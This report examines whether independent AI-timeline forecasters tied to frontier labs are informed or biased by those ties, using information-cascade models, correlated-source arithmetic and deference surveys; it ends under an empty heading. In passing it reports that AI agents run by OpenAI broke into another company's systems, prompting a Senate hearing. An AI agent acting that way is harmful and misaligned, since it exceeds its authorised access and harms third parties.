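# Do Ties to Frontier AI Labs Inform or Bias Independent Forecasts of AI Timelines?

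## Who forecasts AI timelines, and how they are tied to the labs

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of capability. People often quote one as a single year, usually the median forecast: the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The frontier labs, meaning the companies that train the most capable AI models, have expectations of their own about these dates. So do a number of people outside the labs, and many of the best known of them live in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they share friends, offices, homes or career histories with lab employees. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Berkeley, where much of the outside forecasting goes on, is a short train ride across the bay. (Google DeepMind, the other company that usually makes the list,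 has its headquarters in London.)

A forecast published in August 2026 by Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, shows what a full timeline includes. It gives probabilities for when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which the group defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's mathematical model gave about a 70% chance of this by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought those figures too confident and cut them to 60% and 80%, as the AI Futures Project explained in its August update. His median therefore falls before 2030, but he leaves a 20% chance that the milestone comes after January 2035 or never. The forecast assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

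Other forecasters use other milestones, which makes timelines hard to compare. *Announcing Epoch*, the founding statement of the research group Epoch AI, focused on transformative AI, meaning systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. An Automated Coder is a narrower milestone and could come years earlier, so two people who both name 2030 may disagree about how fast AI will progress if they have different milestones in mind.

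Governments have started to listen to these forecasts. On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, after agents run by OpenAI had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), who leads the AI Futures Project, told the senators he would guess a 50% chance that the companies automate AI research itself by the end of 2028. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use around half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting the share to something like 10%. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that senators split over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead. How much of that risk is worth running depends a good deal on when AI research will be automated, and a senator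 who expected this in 2060 could reasonably wait. Two weeks before the hearing, Senator Bernie Sanders had scheduled a private briefing for senators on the dangers of AI, and The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* named another forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, among the three speakers.

Funders care about timelines because research that needs fifteen years to mature is a poor investment if the milestone is four years off. Individuals also choose degrees and careers based on guesses about what machines will be able to do by the time they finish. When the journalist Jasmine Sun asked AI researchers what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them had no idea, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to a podcast interview with Sun.

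### The forecasters and where they work

In this report, an independent forecaster is someone who publishes AI timelines while not working for a frontier lab. Much of what these forecasters have written or relied on comes from five organisations.

The AI Futures Project, in Berkeley, is the most prominent forecaster of AI timelines and probably the most controversial. Its staff wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research, and they now revise their timelines roughly every quarter. The revisions can be large. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved about as far.

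METR, also in Berkeley, mostly measures what AI systems can do. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, rates an AI agent by the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. By METR's account, this length doubled about every seven months for six years, a roughly thousandfold increase. Many people have extended this trend to forecast AI timelines, and METR's *Why donate?* describes the research as "now central to forecasts of when AI will have transformative impacts". An error in METR's measurements would therefore affect several timelines that appear independent.

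Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models. They wanted more rigour "in place of the hype and vibes", according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. The organisation now keeps databases of chips, data centres and the computing power used in training, runs its own tests of new models, and makes forecasts from the trends. Its staff work around the world, and one job advertisement offered a fully remote post with the option of an office in Berkeley for anyone living nearby.

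Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, funds much of this field. Cotra worked there in 2020 when she wrote a report that used the computing power of the human brain to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. For some years, other forecasters used her report as their starting point. She has since joined METR's technical staff.

The Forecasting Research Institute is further from the labs. It has advertised fully remote research posts, and its chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, on the other side of the country. The institute assembles panels of subject experts and skilled forecasters and publishes their predictions on AI, bioweapons and nuclear risk. The forecasters include superforecasters, who are selected for a strong record on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions.

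These groups share people and funders. Ryan Greenblatt, now at METR, co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, with five others. Epoch AI announced at its founding that it worked closely with Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed Coefficient Giving and is now Epoch's main donor by a wide margin. Even the more distant Forecasting Research Institute has received money from the same funder. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* records a $100,000 grant to the institute to test how well language models forecast. That grant is small, but a wholly unrelated second opinion is hard to find.

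### Kinds of tie

A connected forecaster is an independent forecaster with social, housing, career, financial or access ties to a frontier lab. The examples below are on the public record, and none shows that anyone's forecast is wrong. The ties differ a good deal in what information or influence they could carry.

METR and the AI Futures Project have both worked from 2150 Shattuck Avenue, an office tower in downtown Berkeley that also houses other groups concerned with AI risk. Sharing a building ties the forecasters mainly to one another, and to the labs only through visitors and acquaintances. But someone from a lab who came to lunch there could talk to several organisations in an hour, and a single remark might then show up in several forecasts.

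Past employment is a stronger tie, and Kokotajlo is the obvious example. His job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI. He told the Senate that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely. Former employees keep their sense of how the work is done, but their knowledge of unreleased systems goes out of date within months. They may also leave with a low opinion of the company. Kokotajlo seems unlikely to repeat OpenAI's publicity, but he might have kept the sense he got there of how fast AI was advancing.

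Forecasters also move to the labs. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, reported that Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and published his own AI timelines while he was there. He had sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and in 2017 had shared a house with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. A later job cannot have supplied the evidence for an earlier forecast, although such moves are some evidence of who is drawn to the labs. The prospect of a later job could influence a forecast, however, and nearly everyone in the field has that prospect. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the organisation competes directly with frontier labs for staff.

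Friendships and shared events are the least documented ties to the labs. Sun, the journalist whom Qureshi introduced, has spent her time at the parties and conferences of Silicon Valley's AI circles and has interviewed people there off the record. A person in that setting could hear a fact about an unreleased model or just pick up the opinions common in the group, and may not be able to tell which.

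Financial ties are easier to trace, at least where an organisation lists them. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists paid and collaborative work with the frontier developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI developed the mathematics test FrontierMath for OpenAI, and its work with Anthropic was a small pilot in 2024. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks because, it says, gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. Epoch AI says that before taking on a partner, it considers whether it will keep full editorial independence. Philanthropy probably influences it far more than any single company does. Coefficient Giving has contributed about $47.8 million since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. That total is more than nine-tenths of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. If funding biases its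 forecasts, Coefficient Giving's expectations seem a more likely cause than OpenAI's.

The last kind of tie is access under contract. METR tests models before their public release and accepts limits on what it can disclose in return. When its staff, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, they worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share their findings with outsiders, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. The work has since grown. In October 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. After the Hugging Face break-in, its investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, an early form of the embedded evaluation that labs have now begun to allow.

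METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets strict rules on what staff may say about AI labs. It describes six levels of secrecy and assigns animal codenames to unreleased models, which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which lab is meant. Employees may not comment on labs based on non-public information. They should avoid even saying that no lab is close to being able to do some task, because that also reveals information. The document lists forecasting on public prediction markets, where staff may have inside knowledge of the question, among the easy ways to slip up. The people outside the labs who know the most about unreleased systems must therefore keep that knowledge out of their public forecasts, but it is unclear whether anyone who has seen a model can really do so.

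### Three senses of "independent"

Calling a forecast independent may mean that no lab employs the forecaster. This report uses the term in that sense, and all five organisations meet the standard. It is a low bar, and whether a forecaster meets it can change over time. Kokotajlo did not meet it while he was at OpenAI, and Karnofsky stopped meeting it in January 2025.

They may instead mean that no lab pays the forecaster, and the groups differ on this. Epoch AI takes commissions from labs. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies and now cannot take donations from frontier lab employees. Under an older rule that Barnes described, it could take them if the donors were not senior decision-makers and lab employees supplied less than half its funding. But the companies do give METR large amounts of free model use, for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Barnes counted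 free access, which a lab could withdraw, among the organisation's conflicting incentives.

The most demanding meaning is that the forecaster does not share the labs' sources of belief. A person can take no salary and no money from any lab and still fail this test, and the August update from the AI Futures Project makes it possible to see how. One of its methods starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially and asks when uplift will reach the level of an Automated Coder:

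months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives a milestone date of May 2028.

To estimate today's uplift, Kokotajlo weighed a METR study against an internal Anthropic survey, which averaged 4, and a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. The METR study found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR itself thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. For the doubling time, Kokotajlo again used Anthropic's surveys. Staff there had reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later, which implies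 a doubling every two months, or about every three and a half months after he allowed for an unusually strong new model. He settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt that growth was slower.

The result depends on these choices. The same formula gives November 2027 with a doubling time of three and a half months, and May 2029 with five months but METR's 1.2 as the starting point. Kokotajlo grants that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but he replies that a steady bias would not create a trend, so the growth is real unless the bias has been growing too. That argument is fair, but the two surveys are weak support for it, because the earlier figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

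Anyone with the survey figures could have put them into the formula without knowing anyone at Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists, wherever they live, can also read the same published benchmarks as everyone in Berkeley. But Greenblatt's private estimate and the decision to trust two particular colleagues over the survey trend depended on personal connections. Independence from such contacts is not clearly a virtue, because the labs build the systems being forecast, and a forecaster who refused all evidence from them would lose some of the best evidence available.

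When connected forecasters and lab employees agree that powerful AI is close, there are several possible explanations. Lab staff may have shared facts that the public lacks, or they may have passed on excitement or alarm without the facts to support it. It is also possible that little passed between them, and that the people who settle near the labs already expected powerful AI soon when they arrived.

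## Information, contagion and selection: three reasons connected forecasters might agree with the labs

Suppose a forecaster in Berkeley with several close friends at a frontier lab publishes a median of 2030 for the automation of AI research. The forecaster could have arrived at that date in very different ways.

Perhaps a friend told her about an unreleased model that could already do work she had thought was years away, and she moved her median from 2040 to 2030. In that case the friendship gave her private information, meaning facts relevant to AI progress that lab staff know and the public doesn't yet. She moved her forecast about as far as those facts justified, and someone without friends at a lab who learned the same facts could have made the same revision.

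Or perhaps she learned nothing of substance, but after two years of dinners with people who were planning their lives around 2030, her median drifted from 2040 to theirs. This is contagion, in which a belief passes between people through contact, without matching evidence. Her friends may have been passing on hype, meaning expectations stronger than the speaker's evidence supports, but they may also have been entirely sincere. Long timelines can spread the same way, and a forecaster surrounded by sceptics might pick up a median of 2060.

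She may instead have arrived at her 2030 forecast by reading public papers in Ohio, and moved to Berkeley because of it. This would be selection, where people who already expect AI soon are more likely to join a lab, befriend its staff or move near it. Philosophy of religion has the same problem. About 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey, according to a comment on Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022). Studying the arguments may have converted some of them, but believers are probably also more likely to choose the subject.

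Suppose a forecaster with friends at the labs moves her forecast from 2040 to 2030. If selection explains the agreement, she would have published 2030 even without those friendships. If information or contagion explains it, she would still be at 2040. Information and contagion are harder to tell apart, even for her, because a confident remark from a well-placed friend is some evidence. The influence becomes contagion when she changes her forecast more than the remark justifies.

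Readers should treat her forecast differently in each case. If she has private information, they should move their own forecasts towards hers, because hers reflects facts they lack. If she picked up the belief from her friends, her forecast mostly repeats theirs. If she chose her friends partly because they agreed with her, her reasoning deserves the same weight it would have had in Ohio, but their agreement is unsurprising and so adds little evidence.

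Real histories probably mix information, contagion and selection. She might have reached 2036 from public papers, moved to Berkeley as a result, shortened her median to 2033 after hearing about the model, and drifted to 2030 over a year of dinners. She would still publish 2030, and to separate selection from contagion we would at least need to know what she believed before she moved.

### How sensible copying loses information

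Contagion can leave a group badly informed even when everyone in it reasons correctly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows this with a model. People decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new crop, that is equally likely to be worth adopting or not. Each person gets a private hint that is right with probability p, which is more than one half. Each also sees what everyone earlier chose, but not their hints.

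A later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, gives the people names. Ann chooses first and follows her hint. Bob can work out Ann's hint from her choice. If his own hint agrees with it, he does what she did, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose that both of them adopt. Carol knows that Ann's hint was favourable and that Bob's probably was too. Together these outweigh one unfavourable hint of her own, so she adopts whatever her hint says. Her choice therefore tells the next person nothing, and he is in the same position as she was. Everyone after that adopts as well. (If Ann and Bob choose differently, their hints cancel and Carol starts afresh, as if she were first.)

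In an information cascade, people copy earlier opinions, so the opinions of many can rest on the evidence of a few. A thousand people may make the same choice because of two hints. If each hint has probability p of being right, the chance that no cascade has started after an even number n of people is (p − p²) raised to the power n/2. That is below 0.1% after ten people, even when the hints are barely better than coin tosses. Cascades are also often wrong. With hints that are right 75% of the time, a thousand people choosing in sequence in the 1992 model settle on the correct choice about 81% of the time, only slightly better than one person who consults nobody. If they could also see one another's hints, they would almost certainly get it right.

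One version of the model fits the labs fairly well. If the first person to choose has even a slightly better hint than the others, and they know this, everyone after the first ignores their own hint and copies. The group then does exactly as well as the first person alone. A forecaster who thinks lab employees know more than she does may be right to follow them, but when twenty forecasters do this, a reader learns no more from their agreement than from the lab employees' opinions.

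The difference between seeing hints and seeing choices matters here too. If a lab employee is allowed to tell friends a date but not the confidential result behind it, the friends are in Carol's position, because they know the employee's conclusion but can't weigh the evidence for it.

Because a cascade rests on little evidence, a small amount of new public evidence can overturn it. In the same model, with hints that are right 75% of the time, releasing an average of ten public hints over a thousand decisions raises the chance of ending up right from 81% to 98%. Published tests of AI systems could similarly improve timeline forecasts, but only to the extent that they are separate tests and not repeated citations of one.

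The comparison is limited because an AI timeline is a number rather than a yes-or-no choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite Lee's result that behaviour generally converges on the truth when people can choose from a continuous range of actions. A forecaster who shifts her median from 2034 to 2033 reveals a little of her own evidence even if she relies heavily on others. But to use that evidence, a listener has to know how much of each person's number is new, which requires knowing who has already listened to whom, and few people in a social circle keep track of that.

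Double counting is a simpler mistake than a cascade: someone hears one opinion through several friends and treats it as several opinions. In another comment on Clarke's essay, Evan Gaensbauer recalled more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to reach a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that a lot of smart people they trusted were saying so. Gaensbauer spoke to a couple of those people and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind. A dozen independent judgments would have been strong evidence, but these seem to have had one source. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, although Gaensbauer no longer remembers what the threshold was. The claim was therefore quite possibly based on private information, but anyone who treated each person's opinion as separate evidence would still have been too sure of it.

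### What ten friends are worth

The overlap between sources can be given a number. Take n estimates that are equally noisy, so that each has the same error variance, σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two sources' errors: 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The average of all n estimates then has an error variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The average of m fully independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

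effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The result goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can add "tend to be remarkably low". No matter how many sources there are, their effective number never exceeds 1/ρ.

Suppose a forecaster estimates that a milestone is 20 years away, and ten friends at one lab all say 5. Suppose also that all eleven estimates are equally noisy and that her errors are unrelated to her friends' errors. If she counts the friends as ten independent sources, the average is (20 + 10 × 5)/11, or about 6.4 years. But the friends work together, and their errors might have a correlation of 0.8. They would then count as only 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent sources, and the average would be (20 + 1.2 × 5)/2.2, or about 11.8 years.

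| Correlation between the friends' errors | Effective number of friends | Resulting average (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 11.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 12.5 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the friends' opinions justify moving from 20 years to 11.8. If the forecaster moves all the way to 6.4, the extra five years or so are contagion, because no evidence supports them. The error comes from counting her friends' correlated opinions as independent sources, and it can occur even when nobody lies or exaggerates.

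This result depends heavily on how much more lab employees know than she does. If they do know more, their estimates are less noisy than hers and deserve more weight. If each friend's typical error were half the size of hers, the ten friends' estimates together would count as much as about 4.9 estimates as good as hers, and the weighted average would fall to 7.6 years. Her own estimate also may not be independent, if she formed it among the same people. If her errors were as correlated with her friends' errors as theirs are with one another, the plain average of 6.4 years would be the best estimate, but she should be much less confident in it than if it came from eleven independent sources.

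Nobody has measured ρ for AI timelines among lab employees, since the errors will only be known once the milestones arrive. Other fields suggest that high values are realistic. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled why experts give similar answers and found that overlap in the cues available to them was central. Colleagues at one lab see many of the same internal results. Broomell and Budescu also collected earlier measurements of correlations between experts, which ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The average was lower, at 0.60, among thirteen *Time* magazine staff who forecast its advertising pages. But good judges agree partly because they are right, so agreement between experts' answers can overstate the correlation between their errors. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) found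 that averaging the forecasts of more professional economic forecasters brings sharply diminishing gains, as the formula predicts.

AI systems that grade other systems' answers allow a more direct check, because researchers can compare each verdict with a trusted label. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten such judges, which makes them about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models, each from a different company, were right more often, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them only as informative as 1.4 independent judges. AI judges are a loose analogy for human forecasters, but the result suggests that friends at three different labs may not be three independent sources, and that well-informed people may make related mistakes.

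Forecasters who start with unrelated errors can come to share them by talking to each other. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (Fernandes, 2024) models experts who hear some of the others' forecasts and average them with their own before reporting to an outsider, who then averages the reports. If everyone listens only to one central person, that person's view makes up half of each report and half of the outsider's average, however many people contribute. The average of even a very large crowd is then only about as accurate as the average of four independent forecasts. But if everyone listens to the same number of people, the outsider loses nothing, because each original forecast ends up with equal weight. In this model, conversation makes the outsider's average less accurate when a few people have far more listeners than the rest.

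### Whom people deferred to in 2022

Clarke suspected in October 2022 that AI timelines had this problem. Many people would give a date when asked, but few seemed to have worked one out, and they rarely said where theirs came from. Clarke worried that people were treating one another's dates as separate evidence when everything they knew came from perhaps ten people. That would make them overconfident, and groups whose members mostly talked to each other could converge on a date for no good reason.

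Clarke ran a survey that month on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where much of the public discussion of AI timelines takes place. It asked respondents to name the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most, where deferring means adopting a view because someone else holds it. Respondents could also name themselves. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that 91 people replied.

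The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any answer below them. Next were Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, each mentioned roughly twice as often as anyone further down. Weighting first choices more heavily than third choices changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

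Even this short list overstates the number of separate sources. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano into one cluster around Open Philanthropy because their views depended on similar assumptions and arguments. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular people on the list were deferring to those at the top.

The survey is out of date, because it closed before the release of ChatGPT and both the forecasts and the leading forecasters have changed since. Even for 2022, it is weak evidence. Clarke advertised it in a forum post and anyone could answer, so the sample was self-selected, and Clarke doubted that it represented even the forums' users. The survey did not ask how much weight respondents gave to each name, and it let them decide how much thought makes a borrowed view their own.

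That last gap matters because so many people named themselves. One commenter pointed out that having your own view is prestigious in these circles, and suggested that the survey really measured whom people claim to defer to. A respondent later admitted to having perhaps been too eager to claim an independent view, when they actually had a mixture of confusion, disagreement with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them.

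If that was common, the survey understates deference. The survey is decent evidence that a few people shaped the timelines of many others on these forums, but much weaker evidence about the labs. It did not cover where those few people got their own views, and the outside forecaster named most often worked for a grantmaker.

### Separating impressions from final views

As a remedy, Clarke proposed that people explain where their dates come from. Someone might say that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model, or that they trust Cotra because she has thought about it most. People with enough knowledge can give two forecasts. Their independent impression is what they would believe from their own reasoning, before adjusting for what others think, and their final view includes that adjustment. Listeners can then combine the impressions without counting anyone twice,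 and use the final views to make decisions.

In his August 2026 forecast, Kokotajlo gave both the doubling time Anthropic's surveys suggested to him and the longer one he adopted partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Readers can therefore work out that the change delayed his date by six months, and those who also consult Lifland and Greenblatt can avoid counting their opinion twice.

People may not be able to tell the two views apart. Emrik, a commenter on Clarke's essay, described keeping them separate as hard and confusing, and thought that "they bleed into each other over time". Technical arguments do not solve this, because someone who hears a technical reason to think AI is a few years away may believe they are weighing the reason when they are mostly trusting the speaker. The arguments they hear are also filtered, since a friend with a short timeline may not know or mention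 the best counterarguments.

Another forecaster, who put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%, tries to state probabilities close to their own impression to avoid starting a cascade. But they find it hard to remove deference from that impression, because it came from talking to a wide range of people. This is a serious problem for connected forecasters, whose conversations are the influence in question, and their stated impressions are probably less independent than they look. Readers still learn more from an imperfect separation of impression and deference than from a single date.

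### Which way deference pushes

Some years ago, when Cotra's median was still around 2050, Kokotajlo argued that copying among forecasters was one of the main reasons timelines were as long as they were. He was replying online to a critic who worried that he was encouraging a cascade by treating short timelines as normal without publishing enough evidence. Kokotajlo agreed that cascades were a big problem, but he had polled readers of a post about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power, and the timelines they reached independently were notably shorter than their final ones. He added that people who expected AI within 15 years often kept quiet, or were evasive about their reasons, because they thought the information dangerous. He also said that short timelines sounded crazier to the public.

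The poll is weak evidence, as Kokotajlo acknowledged, because people who read and answered his post were probably unusually open to short timelines. A final timeline longer than someone's first impression also doesn't prove that there was a cascade. Someone whose impression is 10 years, and who learns that most informed people say 30, should normally move towards 30. This would be a mistake only if they counted the same few opinions many times. But Kokotajlo is right that copying pulls people towards the views of the most influential voices. In 2022 the most influential outside forecaster had a fairly long timeline, whereas a forecaster who now lives among lab employees with short timelines would be pulled towards a shorter one.

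Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks people should generally defer much less. He thinks deference makes sense when someone has a good record on the exact subject, belongs to a profession such as mathematics that reliably selects for being right, keeps making arguments that prove correct, or is honest and much smarter than the listener. He argued that superforecasters meet none of these conditions on AI, so their views should hardly change anyone's mind. He also thinks groups reason better when each member tries to understand the subject, because constantly adjusting to everyone else leads to fewer new ideas, more cascades, and beliefs that people can't explain as well as the people they came from. Larsen therefore wants people to state their own views even when deferring would make them right more often, because listeners learn more that way.

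One critic replied that forming one's own view doesn't protect a forecaster from groupthink, because the people around forecasters affect which counterarguments they look for and which assumptions seem reasonable. As a compromise, the critic suggested that forecasters argue from their own views but act on a mixture that takes outsiders' doubts into account. This seems right, especially for connected forecasters. A Berkeley forecaster who stopped deferring to everyone would keep the assumptions she absorbed from her friends and give up the outside opinions most likely to correct them.

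In the example of the ten friends, adding an eleventh from the same lab raises the effective number of sources from 1.220 to 1.222. Adding an outsider with unrelated errors instead raises it by 0.5, even if the outsider's estimate has twice the error variance of a friend's. This assumes that the outsider is as likely to err in one direction as in the other. Larsen denies this of superforecasters, who he thinks have consistently underestimated AI progress.

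## What lab employees know, and how much of it reaches outsiders

How far a forecaster should move her forecast towards those of her friends at a lab depends mainly on how much more they know than she does. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, is one of the few people to have put a number on this. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), he compared joining a frontier lab, where he would see whatever its employees normally see, with staying outside and owning a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know n months later. His median guess, in May 2026, was that the two would be equally useful to him if n were 2.5.

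He was not very sure of this figure. It was close to the median answer of the lab employees he had asked, but he had not run a proper survey and hoped that someone would.

Shlegeris was estimating how much the information would help him make AI go well, and a good deal of that information has no bearing on timelines. He also reads what the labs publish, hears the rumours, and talks to lab researchers all the time, so his 2.5 months is the gap between an employee and a well-connected outsider. The gap between an employee and an outsider without those contacts must be larger, but he did not estimate it.

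### What the 2.5 months consists of

Shlegeris divided inside knowledge into three areas and thought safety practice was the most important. Employees know far more than outsiders about how labs train models to behave well, what goes wrong, and how labs fix it. His main example was character training, which shapes the personality and values a model displays. Employees also see how their colleagues react to evidence that a model is misbehaving, which isn't exactly secret but is hard to judge from outside. Some employees he knows had moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI because of what they learned at work, while others told him the inside information made little difference.

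He ranked knowledge of what models can do second. OpenAI finished the main training run for GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Shlegeris would have liked to know during that time how much smarter it was than people might have expected. The company also kept the work behind o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. The project, which outsiders heard of as "Q*", existed by November 2023, and o1 came out in September 2024. But he thought competition had since forced labs to release models soon after finishing them, so employees no longer learn about new capabilities much earlier than everyone else. Even when Anthropic held back its Mythos model, the company published test results a month after its staff began using the model. Employees can also be as surprised as anyone. ChatGPT's reception astonished the people who built it,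 and the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was better than most employees of American labs had expected.

Algorithms and model designs came last. Shlegeris doubted that the labs have many important technical secrets, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were not far behind the labs' own despite having less computing power and worse data. He gave three exceptions:

- Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them.
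- OpenAI staff probably learned well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on long tasks would not be enough for massive gains.
- OpenAI was at first secretive about using reinforcement learning to improve a model's written reasoning, although Shlegeris had heard that it wrongly assumed its competitors already knew.

A timeline forecaster would rank these areas differently. Knowing how a lab does character training is little help in predicting when AI will automate research, whereas Shlegeris thought early knowledge of the Chinchilla laws would have helped to predict progress. He thinks employees are furthest ahead on character training, the area that matters least for timelines, so their lead over him on timelines alone is probably shorter than 2.5 months.

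Most of Shlegeris's commenters thought he had missed something. One wrote that people inside a lab work on an idea for years before the lab knows whether it will succeed. Many of these ideas fail, but the commenter still found them a much better guide than what researchers post on Twitter. Knowing about these ideas could matter more for timelines than early access to a finished model, because a forecast for 2032 depends on methods that don't work yet. But it would help only if employees could tell which ideas were promising.

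The same commenter believed that labs had kept many trade secrets from public research, and that far more of these passed between labs than reached open-weight developers. They could not explain why open-weight models were nonetheless so close behind. Perhaps the developers had trained them on the outputs of stronger models (distillation), the models were worse than they looked, or the secrets didn't matter much. Another commenter thought open-weight models really were further behind than they looked, because their developers concentrate on coding and agent tasks and more often have test questions in their training data. But they attributed the labs' lead mostly to computing power and agreed that the labs had few important secrets.

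Someone else said that employees learn much more from running their own experiments than they would from reading everything inside a lab. If so, a forecaster who hears about the work from a friend at a lab gets only part of what the friend knows, even if the friend hides nothing.

Lab employees who are sure that their own lab has found the way to some capability may also ignore outside research on it. One commenter compared labs to established companies that knew about their start-up rivals but dismissed them. Not everyone at a lab has special experience with the technology, either. In an earlier online discussion, a researcher who had been running AI agents on their own machines thought they had more practice at it than most lab employees, who had other jobs to do. The researcher also noted that companies were more cautious about letting agents run without restrictions.

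### Whether a few months' lead matters

Three Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, had already argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024) that a lead of this size was no reason to trust the labs' predictions. One section of the essay is headed "Let's stop deferring to insiders". The essay appeared in December, just after news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Industry leaders had assured people that making models bigger would keep working for several more years, but many now said that future progress would come from letting models think for longer. The three researchers took the sudden change as a sign that these leaders had been guessing like everyone else.

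They accepted that employees see things outsiders don't, such as the performance of unreleased models. But so many companies were near the front, some of them publishing their models and methods, that this gave insiders an advantage of at most a few months, which they called "minor in the context of, say, 3-year forecasts". They also thought people overestimate what the labs are hiding. Insiders had long hinted that outsiders would worry more if they knew the facts, yet the whistleblowers who eventually came forward relied mostly on the same speculation as everyone else. (The essay made an exception for how OpenAI handled safety internally, about which the whistleblowers did reveal new facts.)

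Narayanan and colleagues also gave technical expertise little weight. They wrote that universities have as much of it as the labs, and that most AI forecasts crudely extrapolate trends, which doesn't require it. They added that the spread of a technology also depends on business and society, which engineers tend to neglect, and that insiders have commercial reasons for what they say.

The labs' trouble with their next models is better evidence against trusting executives than against trusting employees. If large training runs had disappointing results, the people who ran them knew for some time that progress was harder than the public assurances implied. A forecaster with a candid friend on one of those teams could have lengthened her timeline before the news broke. The essay's argument mostly concerns what chief executives tell investors, which may be quite different from what engineers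 tell their friends.

The essay's timing also shows how short an insider's lead can be. Narayanan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether o1's mathematics results would keep improving with more computing time per problem or soon level off. Two days later, OpenAI announced o3, a successor with much higher scores. OpenAI's staff presumably had a good idea of the answer when the essay appeared, and outsiders had one by the end of that week.

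### What a short lead is worth

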